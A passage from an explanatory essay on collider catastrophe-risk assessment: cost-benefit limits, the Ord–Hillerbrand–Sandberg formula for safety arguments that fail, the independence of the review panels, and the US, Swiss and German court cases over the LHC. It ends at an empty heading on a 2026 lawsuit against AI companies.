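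It is unclear whether Posner's probability of 1 in 10 million is annual or covers the whole decade. *The End of the World As We Know It*, Daniel Hemel's review in Harvard's student newspaper, gives it for the decade, but Parson's total of $500 million works only if it is annual. On Hemel's reading, the expected loss would be about $50 million and RHIC would be worth running.

The value of a life is just as debatable. Economists estimate it from how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, or how much extra they must earn to accept one. For rich countries, the estimate is usually several million dollars. Posner cut this a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million, arguing among other things that people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson found none of the arguments persuasive. People pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but that doesn't justify valuing each life less,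 and they often overestimate tiny risks that they dread or cannot control.

The reduction also perversely makes the death of everyone count as a smaller loss than the death of 1.5 billion people. Posner used $2 million per life for a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill that many, with an annual probability of 1 in 250,000. The loss comes to $3 quadrillion, five times what he assigned to human extinction.

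The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs. The higher value of extinction, $60 quadrillion, uses $5 million per life. The two lower probabilities are the supernova bound and the strongest lunar bound.

| Annual probability | Expected loss, extinction at $600 trillion | Net value of RHIC | Expected loss, extinction at $60 quadrillion | Net value of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (Posner) | $500 million | −$100 million | $50 billion | −$50 billion |
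| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | $10 million | +$390 million | $1 billion | −$600 million |
| 2 × 10⁻¹² | $10,000 | +$400 million | $1 million | +$399 million |

The result also depends on the value of the research. If it is $200 million a year instead of $250 million, RHIC only breaks even before counting the risk, and Posner himself suspected that the true value was close to zero. Parson concluded that the numbers were too malleable to decide the question, and that people would probably choose inputs to fit a decision they had made for other reasons. The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told Hemel that the risk was too close to zero for this kind of analysis to help at all.

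Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that simple cost-benefit analysis, applied to one danger at a time, breaks down when society faces several possible catastrophes. Economists have nonetheless built models of AI risk that weigh a chance of extinction against economic growth.

Posner's method has the advantage of showing what a limit depends on. It can be run backwards to find the annual probability of catastrophe at which RHIC's expected loss would equal its $400 million surplus. That probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at $50,000 per life and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at $5 million. Replacing Posner's 12 billion lives with Kent's 10¹⁷, still at $50,000 each, lowers it to about 10⁻¹⁴. Giving full weight to the distant future therefore leads to a very strict limit, even after counting the benefits of the research.

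### The yardsticks compared

The table below compares all the limits on a common basis, assuming a ten-year project and a world of 6 billion people. Compton's figure was for a single explosion, so its annual value is given only for comparison. Expected deaths are totals for the whole project and count only people already alive.

The limits differ by 16 orders of magnitude, and about seven of those come from Kent's decision to count future lives. Whether the supernova bound for RHIC, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, was reassuring therefore depends on which limit is used. The bound meets Compton's limit, Posner's break-even point and the looser asteroid test. It fails the stricter asteroid test and the cost-benefit test with an ordinary value of life, and it exceeds all of Kent's limits.

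| Yardstick | Highest probability per year | Highest probability per project | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation target, read as a limit for each individual | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Compton's limit, as Buck reported it | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 18,000 |
| Cost-benefit break-even for RHIC, $50,000 per life (Posner's inputs) | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | about 5,000 |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 60 to 600 |
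| Cost-benefit break-even for RHIC, $5 million per life | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | about 50 |
| Kent's guess at what most people would accept | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
| Kent's ceiling for a negligible risk, which should be well below this | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| Chemical accident criterion, extended to the whole world | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| Radiation target, read as a limit on expected deaths (Kent) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00005 |
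| The same, with 10¹⁷ future lives (Kent) | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |

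## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Each of these limits has to be compared with a calculated risk, and the calculation could be mistaken. The physicists who reviewed RHIC and the LHC often chose pessimistic values for uncertain quantities, but none estimated the chance that their own reasoning was wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord objected to this in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, published on Practical Ethics in April 2008, a few months before the LHC's first beams. Ord wrote that physicists in the late nineteenth century would have used Newton's mechanics to conclude, wrongly, that no experiment could curve space and time and that lasers were impossible, and that they would have been at least as certain as CERN's directors.

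In *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), Ord's colleague Anders Sandberg called the point simple but important, and added that the right kind of estimate was unclear. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand worked out an answer later that year in *Probing the Improbable*, and published the final version in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010.

### The formula

Let X be the event that the catastrophe happens and A the event that a report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers want to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe. The rules of probability connect them:

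P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

¬A means "not A", so P(¬A) is the probability that the argument has failed, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if it has.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate of the risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

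Even when a report calls a catastrophe impossible, which sets P(X|A) to zero, P(X) can still be above zero. The next table repeats the example for other reported risks and keeps the reader's two doubts at one in a thousand each.

| Risk according to the report | Risk after allowing for argument failure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost exactly 1 in 10 | negligible |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
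| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | doubled |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| zero | 1 in a million | no longer zero |

The correction therefore matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. In this example, it exceeds the report's figure once that figure is below one in a million, the product of the two doubts. The stakes must also be high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth addressing, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

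Ord and colleagues argue that an error is more likely to have made the report's figure too low than too high, because when the figure is close to zero, practically any other value is higher. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose you think an election is 50–50, and then a deranged person reports that an angel gave the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance. You would stay near 50%, and would not adopt the angel's figure by reasoning that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

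The reply assumes that P(X|¬A) is higher than the report's figure. This is less obvious when that figure is only an upper bound. Someone who already thought the risk from RHIC was one in a trillion learned nothing from the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and would have no reason to worry if the bound turned out to be unsound.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To help readers estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts that can fail separately. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculations produce a number from the model. To find the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start with Newton's theory of gravity, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and planets, and calculate the orbits. The theory and model only have to be adequate, meaning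 accurate enough for the question, even if they aren't strictly true. Newton's theory is usually adequate for asteroids.

If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The probability that the model is right is conditional on the theory being right, because a bad theory tends to produce bad models. Calculations can be right or wrong whatever they are about, so P(C) isn't conditional on the theory or the model. If each of the three parts has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the whole argument has about a three in a thousand chance of failing.

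The paper's example of a calculation error is the loss of a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin produced output in imperial units, but the NASA software that received it was written for metric ones. Large calculations are especially prone to this kind of mistake because different groups, sometimes in different countries, do different parts.

The paper's example of a model error is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues blame a model that was too narrow. The designers supposedly understood the nuclear physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7,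 the more common form of lithium in the fuel.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call that widespread explanation false. It is now less clear which part of the argument failed, but the case remains a good example of a failed argument. The yield was more than double what some of the best physicists in the world had predicted for a high-stakes test.

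The paper's example of a theory error has a similar problem. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, a source of heat unknown at the time. But American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* argues that the error came from underestimating how well heat moves inside the Earth, for example by convection, and not from radioactivity. That makes it mostly a model error. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed it out at the time but failed to persuade the scientific establishment.

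Ord's example of Newtonian physicists and lasers is a better case of theory failure. It also resembles the LHC more closely, because physicists already know that their theories of gravity and quantum mechanics do not fit together. Sandberg pointed out in a comment on Ord's post that some safety arguments are less vulnerable to theory failure than others. A calculation from current theory depends entirely on that theory being right. A limit based on something astronomers can observe, such as the rate of supernovae, needs much less theory, though observation selection effects can distort it.

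### How often arguments fail

There are no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields. In 2007, Cokol and colleagues found that journals in the biomedical database MEDLINE retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Of the retractions between 1982 and 2002, 62% were for honest mistakes rather than misconduct. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a minimum.

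Ord and colleagues used studies of hospital drug charts to estimate how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic. The studies find errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of those errors concern the dose, so hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were many orders of magnitude better. They suggested an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. They also cited a finding that 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of mistakes in rounding and copying.

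Basic errors can survive review in physics as well as in medicine. Ord and colleagues concede that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, and a safety report for a famous machine gets far more attention than an average paper. But in March 2007, a magnet that the American laboratory Fermilab had built for the LHC broke its supports in a pressure test. Fermilab (2007) reported that the engineers had left out a lengthwise force and that nobody caught the omission in four design reviews. The laboratory's director was "dumbfounded" that they had missed "some very simple balance of forces", according to Johnson in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. A test revealed that mistake, but there is no safe way to run a comparable test of an argument that a collider won't destroy the Earth.

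The collider risk papers contain errors themselves, including the Brookhaven panel's first safety margin and its figure for black holes. Mistakes also spread from paper to paper. *The Black Hole Case* repeated Kent's accidental doubling of the panel's weakest bound, so it gave the risk as one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000. Johnson later misreported the share of wrong *results* in the two journals, 11%, as one in ten *articles*.

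These examples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give an error rate for physics, but they make a rate of one in a million hard to believe. The exact rate matters less than the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, P(X|¬A). If physics safety reports are a hundred times more reliable than biomedical papers, the risk from argument failure is a hundred times smaller, which is a modest change compared with the uncertainty about P(X|¬A).

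### RHIC's thirty steps and the LHC's limit

Dar and colleagues derived their supernova bound in about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. It would be about 3% if the chance per step were 1 in 1,000, the rate Ord and colleagues suggested for simple calculations.

Ord and colleagues wrote that even the lower figure would "easily overshadow" the bound. But 0.3% is the chance that the argument fails, while the bound is on the chance that RHIC destroys the Earth, so the two can't be compared directly. The added risk exceeds the ten-year bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ only if P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is above about 7 in a million. Many errors would also matter little. For example, an error that doubled the bound to 4 × 10⁻⁸ wouldn't change anyone's mind about RHIC.

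In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument had neglected the observation selection effect. Ord and colleagues rightly take this as proof that experts can miss a serious gap in an important safety argument. But even for vacuum decay, the danger that the flaw affected most, the corrected upper bound on the risk was still extraordinarily small. The correction is also open to doubt, because it relies on a model of how planets form and on a contested kind of reasoning about observers.

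CERN's reviewers gave no probability of catastrophe for the LHC. But Johnson reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, said in a 2008 talk at Oxford that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. By the same arithmetic as for the Moon, the star should in that case have met about 92 fatal black holes. The figure is correct if the argument is correct, but the chance of a mistake in the argument is vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

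Since there was no published figure to correct, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of expected deaths that people would tolerate. Call that number *l*. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, P(X) must be no more than *l* divided by 6.5 billion. The contribution from argument failure cannot be larger than P(X), so

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*.

If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues thought it would be very bold to put P(¬A) much below 1 in 1,000, but assumed 1 in 10,000 for the sake of argument. At that value, P(X|¬A) must be below 0.15%, or below 0.0015% under Kent's limit of ten deaths.

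They considered 0.15% too low to accept without a substantive argument, and without one they found no plausible set of numbers that met the limit. They concluded that CERN's report should not be the last word and that a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics should estimate the missing quantities.

### What to believe if the argument fails

The inequality is only as informative as our estimate of P(X|¬A), and Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what that probability is. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. A bridge may still be strong even if there is a mistake in its calculations. Sandberg himself wrote in a later post, *My adventures in demonology*, that if an argument turns out to be wrong, the risk is usually close to what we would have thought without it.

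P(X|¬A) is therefore roughly a prior, the probability a person would assign before hearing the argument. As Alexander put it, a safety argument with a 1% chance of being flawed can reduce someone's estimate of the risk by a factor of at most 100, even if it concludes that the risk is 10⁻²⁰. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the factor is at most 10,000. The final estimate depends heavily on the prior.

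The table shows how much risk argument failure adds for different values of P(X|¬A), and the expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. The first failure rate is the one Ord and colleagues granted to the LHC report, and the second is near the top of the range for retractions.

| P(X\|¬A) | Added risk if P(¬A) is 1 in 10,000 | Expected deaths | Added risk if P(¬A) is 1 in 100 | Expected deaths |
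|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 6,500 | 10⁻⁴ | 650,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 650 | 10⁻⁵ | 65,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 65 | 10⁻⁶ | 6,500 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 650 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.65 | 10⁻⁸ | 65 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.065 | 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 0.0065 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.65 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.00065 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.065 |

Depending on which row of the table is used, the LHC is either unacceptably dangerous or safer than driving to work. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that prior probabilities matter far more for existential risks than in most of science, because there is so little evidence to update them.

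It isn't hard to argue for a value below 0.15%. Suppose a physicist discards the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars. She might still think there is a 10% chance that gravity is strong enough for the LHC to make black holes, and a 1% chance that they would then be stable. That brings the risk down to 0.1%, before she considers whether a black hole would lose its charge, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. This meets the limit of 1,000 expected deaths, but not Kent's limit of ten. However, her 1% is a judgment that could also be mistaken, and the same theoretical error might have undermined both it and the stellar argument.

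P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe given that the safety argument is flawed, depends on what counts as "the argument". Suppose a report has three independent arguments, each enough to prove safety and each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that at least one is flawed is about 0.3%, but in nearly all such cases two sound arguments remain and there is no danger. The reader has to fall back on the prior probability of catastrophe only if all three are flawed, and the chance of that is one in a billion. Multiplying the prior by 0.3% would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of about 3 million.

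Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's layered case because independent arguments reduce the chance of failure. But their inequality uses a single failure rate, which they estimated by starting from the rate for ordinary papers. This would overstate the LHC report's chance of failure if its layers were fully independent, but they probably aren't. If a tenth of the flaws in the example came from a shared cause that defeated all three arguments, the chance of total failure would be 1 in 10,000, the value Ord and colleagues used.

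Collider history gives a little evidence about P(X|¬A). Physicists have had to correct or replace at least four safety arguments: the Brookhaven panel's first safety margin, the reasoning that ignored selection effects, a 1999 assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, and CERN's reliance on Hawking radiation in 2003. Each time, they looked again and still found no danger. These cases should lower the estimate of P(X|¬A) somewhat, but four harmless failures can rule out only values above about 53% with 95% confidence. Johnson also thinks the pattern may be a sign that the reviewers had decided on their conclusion in advance.

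Very low priors are sometimes reasonable. If a billion people enter a lottery, a particular player has a one in a billion chance of winning. Doubts about the rules barely change that chance because, as Alexander explains, a rigged lottery is no more likely to favour that player than anyone else. Physicists who find the LHC fears absurd seem to think of a black hole destroying the Earth in the same way, as one very specific outcome among countless others. But nobody has a list of equally likely outcomes for a new experiment, as there is for a lottery, so a prior of one in a billion has to be justified some other way.

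### Would it forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't prohibit dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They see no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a disaster, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the expected losses cancel out. The LHC is different because physicists had published theories in which it made black holes, and nobody had described a comparable way that leaving it off could end the world.

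This works for pencils, but it gives a great deal of influence to anyone who can describe a mechanism. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad observes that people can almost always name more high-stakes, low-probability claims. He wants extensive argument before anyone assigns a significant probability to an implausible claim. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry under its usual name, "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough threat seems to justify any precaution.

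Sandberg uses the example of summoning demons. A sceptic may be almost certain that demons don't exist, but many people believe in them, and moving 1% of the way towards their view gives about a 1% probability that demons exist. Sandberg found no principled threshold below which to ignore a risk of destroying the world. One possible threshold is one in 10 billion, below which the expected number of deaths is less than one.

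Arguments that colliders are dangerous can also be wrong. *Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković 2012) examines improbable theories that predict catastrophe with high probability, and concludes that there is no simple way to handle them. Sandberg suggests that a speculative physics paper has perhaps a 1% chance of being right, so a paper that predicts certain doom is only a reason to look more closely. But a 1% chance of certain doom means 65 million expected deaths, so Sandberg's relaxed response makes sense only if the chance that such a paper is right is far below 1%. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to be willing to call some theories extremely improbable before examining them in detail.

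CERN's reviewers do not seem to have answered the paper in print, but some physicists have responded to the general idea that a tiny probability matters. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that quantum mechanics gives a pen a non-zero chance of falling through a table, though nobody has ever seen this happen. CERN told its officials to say that the probability of disaster was zero. Johnson calls Engelen's argument a straw man, since the critics feared that the LHC might make something dangerous that physicists did not understand, not a quantum fluke that could happen anywhere. The chance of the pen falling through the table is calculated within a well-tested theory, whereas the formula concerns the chance that the theory or its application is wrong.

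Ord and colleagues accept that their reasoning applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right and the estimate should be one in a million. The weighted average is about one in 10 million. They conclude that even serious doubt about their method should not change the result by more than a factor of ten.

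The formula is a theorem of probability, so the paper's doubtful history of Kelvin and Castle Bravo doesn't affect it. Doubts about the inputs can change the result much more than doubts about the method. In the paper's opening example, lowering P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the total from one in a million to the report's original one in a billion.

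Their practical advice applies whatever the prior is. Independent teams should repeat the calculations, and analysts should look for separate arguments that reach the same conclusion from different theories. Sandberg later recommended arguments that start from the disaster and work backwards. Showing that the LHC cannot make one particular kind of black hole rules out only that danger, while the cosmic-ray argument covers any danger that natural collisions would also have produced, including dangers nobody has thought of. Sandberg would accept a broader argument even if it were only half as likely to be correct as a narrower one, provided it covered ten risks instead of one.

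## Who judged collider risk and who could have stopped the experiments

Ord and colleagues wanted independent teams to repeat the calculations behind a safety report. In practice, the laboratories that wanted to run the colliders chose the reviewers. Opponents went to court in several countries, but no court is known to have made its own assessment of the physics.

### The review panels

Kapusta's *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators* describes an early case at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, which created the Bevalac accelerator in 1974 to study dense nuclear matter. An internal committee considered whether the machine might make density isomers, a hypothetical compressed form of nuclear matter, and whether these could destroy the Earth. It judged the possibility remote and concluded the experiments should proceed. A 1993 *Physics Today* article mentioned the episode,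 and its authors ended up on the list of the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to scientists.

RHIC's review was much more open, partly because newspapers had already raised the alarm. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, chose four university physicists: Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale and Frank Wilczek of Princeton. Wilczek had inadvertently helped to start the controversy. When a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* about black holes at RHIC, Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible but that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility".

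The panel dated its report 28 September 1999. Brookhaven announced its release on 6 October, two days after celebrating the collider's commissioning. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), Jaffe said that the panel saw "no reason to delay RHIC operation". Kent understood that the American government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of this first draft, which contained a mistaken safety margin. He knew of no attempt to seek authorization again after the panel revised the draft, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

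CERN's director-general commissioned the 2003 review. Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case*, calls the review panel only "ostensibly" independent, because one of its six members worked at CERN. CERN never presented the 2008 group as independent. Its members, Ellis and colleagues, all gave CERN's Theory Division as their address, though one had a permanent post in Moscow. Giddings, who wrote the black hole study with Mangano, had already obtained a visiting position at CERN. That study and the group's review became public only after CERN's Scientific Policy Committee had approved both.

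CERN's physicists were also worried about the laboratory's survival. The United States Congress had abandoned an even larger collider in Texas. In 2008 Mangano told an audience at Oxford that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". That August, John Ellis gave a talk to arm CERN staff with "ammunition" against the critics. He said the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, because within weeks everyone would know the safety group had been right. Johnson points out that this was false, since a black hole could grow unnoticed inside the Earth for years.

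None of this makes the reviewers' conclusion wrong. A catastrophe would have killed them too, so deliberate deceit is hard to believe. A more plausible problem is that people check a reassuring answer less carefully when they expect and want it, as may have happened with the Brookhaven panel's first safety margin.

### Proposals for a better procedure

Francesco Calogero, a physicist in Rome, had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' movement against nuclear weapons. In a 2000 paper, *Might a Laboratory Experiment Destroy Planet Earth?*, he complained that many physicists, including friends, cared more about the public-relations effect of what they said than about presenting the facts objectively. He proposed having one team of experts argue that an experiment was dangerous and another argue that it was safe.

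Opposed teams would give someone a reason to look for gaps in the safety arguments. Kent looked for gaps in the RHIC bounds, but on his own initiative and after the panel had reported. Someone would still have to decide which gaps to take seriously, and both teams would have to recruit from the same small field.

Kent wanted society to agree on a tolerable probability of catastrophe before anyone calculated the risk of a particular experiment, so that nobody could choose a limit to suit the result. He thought research into whether the experiment met that limit should begin while there was still time to change the plans. He also wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment, and he distrusted the risk analysis of scientists "chosen by institutions to argue for the safety of their experiments". He thought a review that looked like public relations would eventually damage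 the credibility of all scientists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related criticism in a 2008 blog post, *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*. He argued that the Los Alamos physicists wrote LA-602 to find out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, whereas the Brookhaven panel wrote its review to reassure the public. The reports' conclusions fit this contrast, since the Los Alamos physicists asked for further work and the Brookhaven panel saw no reason for delay.

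LA-602 was hardly an independent review. The scientists who wrote it worked for the bomb project and finished it a year after the first test. Because they worked in secret, they had no public to reassure, but no outsider could correct them either. Publishing a review may tempt reviewers to reassure people, but Kent could find the mistakes in the Brookhaven review only because the laboratory had published it.

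### Can only specialists judge the physics?

Physicists met demands for outside reviewers with the serious objection that only physicists could judge the arguments. For example, the German chaos theorist Otto Rössler calculated that the LHC might destroy the Earth in just over five years. A layperson could not have judged whether he was right. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a gravity specialist at a Max Planck institute, to examine Rössler's argument, and Nicolai found it invalid and internally inconsistent.

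The reply is convincing for questions such as whether black holes evaporate, but much less convincing for the rest of a risk assessment. The "comfortable margin of error" in the Brookhaven draft was a mistake about probability, which a statistician could have caught without knowing what a strangelet is. A philosopher helped identify the observation selection effect. Physicists also have no special authority on how many expected deaths are acceptable.

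Some technical expertise was available outside the laboratories. A physicist in the German parliament's research service wrote *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008), a paper on whether black holes at the LHC were dangerous. He finished it in June 2008 and revised it in September, shortly before the machine's first beams.

### The American lawsuit

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, the *Scientific American* reader, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They had no collider safety law to rely on, so they used the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". They argued that American support for the LHC counted as one. Even if they had won, the Act would have required only a pause while the government prepared the study.

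In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. government told the District Court for the District of Hawaii that the LHC was completely safe and attached CERN's 2008 review as evidence. Judge Helen Gillmor considered how much of the project the United States had funded and controlled, and did not have to decide whether the LHC was safe. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and an earlier court had found that 10% was too little. American officials could attend meetings of CERN's council but could not vote.

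Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, about two weeks after the LHC's first beams. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but belonged in the political process.

Wagner appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). They ruled that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff must show that he faces a credible threat of injury, that the conduct he complains of would cause it, and that a ruling in his favour would probably help. The judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. They added that the American government did not control the LHC, and that no ruling could bind CERN because Wagner had never properly served it with the lawsuit.

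The ruling on speculative harm is the part of the decision most relevant to other extinction risks. The judges did not discuss whether a threat to everyone's life should need less evidence than a threat to one person's property. If courts require the same credibility for both, someone who fears a small but real chance of extinction may never get a hearing. The ruling is weak authority for requiring this, though, because the judges had other sufficient grounds for their decision and marked it non-precedential.

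Opponents also sued CERN in Switzerland, where a court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity. CERN has to offer arbitration or something similar for private disputes, but as of 2009 Johnson had found no opponent who had tried it. The European Court of Human Rights refused a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons. The power to stop the LHC lay mainly with CERN's council, where each member state has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions.

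### The German ruling

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, went to court to make Germany use that political route. She wanted it to press CERN's council to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. She argued that the state's duty to protect life required this until somebody had refuted the warnings empirically.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), rejected her complaint on 18 February 2010. Its reasoning had four main steps:

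1. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state has to act.
2. The current state of science and technology must "practically exclude" an apocalyptic event as a consequence of a scientific project.
3. Someone who warns of such an event must still explain coherently how it could happen and respond to attempts to refute the explanation. General distrust of the laws of physics is not enough, and neither is a chain of events that nobody could test independently.
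4. The government is responsible for weighing scientific disputes. Courts check whether it has done so properly, but they do not settle the science.

The judges found that the woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to the translation in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). She said that part of her case relied on ideas nobody had published or worked out, even in outline. The judges held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how it would happen, because otherwise anyone could block any research project by inventing a suitable warning. This is a legal answer to the "Pascal's mugging" problem that does not require the court to set a probability below which it ignores a threat.

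The judges took extinction more seriously than the American court did, but they set no numerical limit for "practically exclude" and left the government to decide whether the LHC met the standard. The government could rely on established scientific opinion, which came largely from physicists who supported the machine. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a later German decision in which the court relied on CERN's own 2003 and 2008 reports to conclude that a hazard was impossible.

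### How a judge could decide without mastering the physics

Johnson thought that American courts had the power to stop an activity merely because it was too dangerous, although they seldom used it. His best example is a 1946 case about a coal company whose mining might have sent a landslide onto a railway. A lower court refused to intervene because a slide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed that decision and said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The case shows that a judge can act on a small chance of a large loss, although the court's statement, taken literally, would forbid almost everything.

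A judge deciding whether a collider is too dangerous would normally listen to expert witnesses. Wilczek, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, the three physicists who filed a brief in the Hawaii case, had all already written publicly to reassure people about RHIC. On appeal, they wished to inform the judges of "the correct scientific approach" (Atlantic Legal Foundation, 2009). A judge who cannot follow the physics has little basis for accepting or rejecting their advice.

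Johnson proposed that the judge should instead examine how the experts had reached their conclusion. The judge would look for four kinds of weakness:

- defective theoretical foundations
- faulty scientific work
- credulity and neglect
- bias and outside influence

A judge could have found signs of most of these problems without solving any equations. CERN changed its main argument about black holes between 2003 and 2008, the Brookhaven panel misread its own safety margin, and the 2008 reviewers were assessing their own laboratory.

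*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023) developed these questions into a legal test that other bodies, such as an international agency, could also apply. Arvidsson noted that an outside reviewer of the science depends largely on the people under review. Under the test, the reviewer therefore judges only whether the risk assessment is as reliable as it should be, without having to estimate the probability of disaster or choose between rival theories.

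This approach is limited because an unreliable assessment can still reach the right answer. Almost any large physics project would also raise concerns about bias, because most qualified experts have ties to it. If a judge finds serious weaknesses in an assessment, the natural remedy is to delay the experiment until someone has done a better review, not to ban it permanently. A delay is much less disruptive than a ban, so a judge could justify it on weaker evidence.

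### The 2026 lawsuit against AI companies

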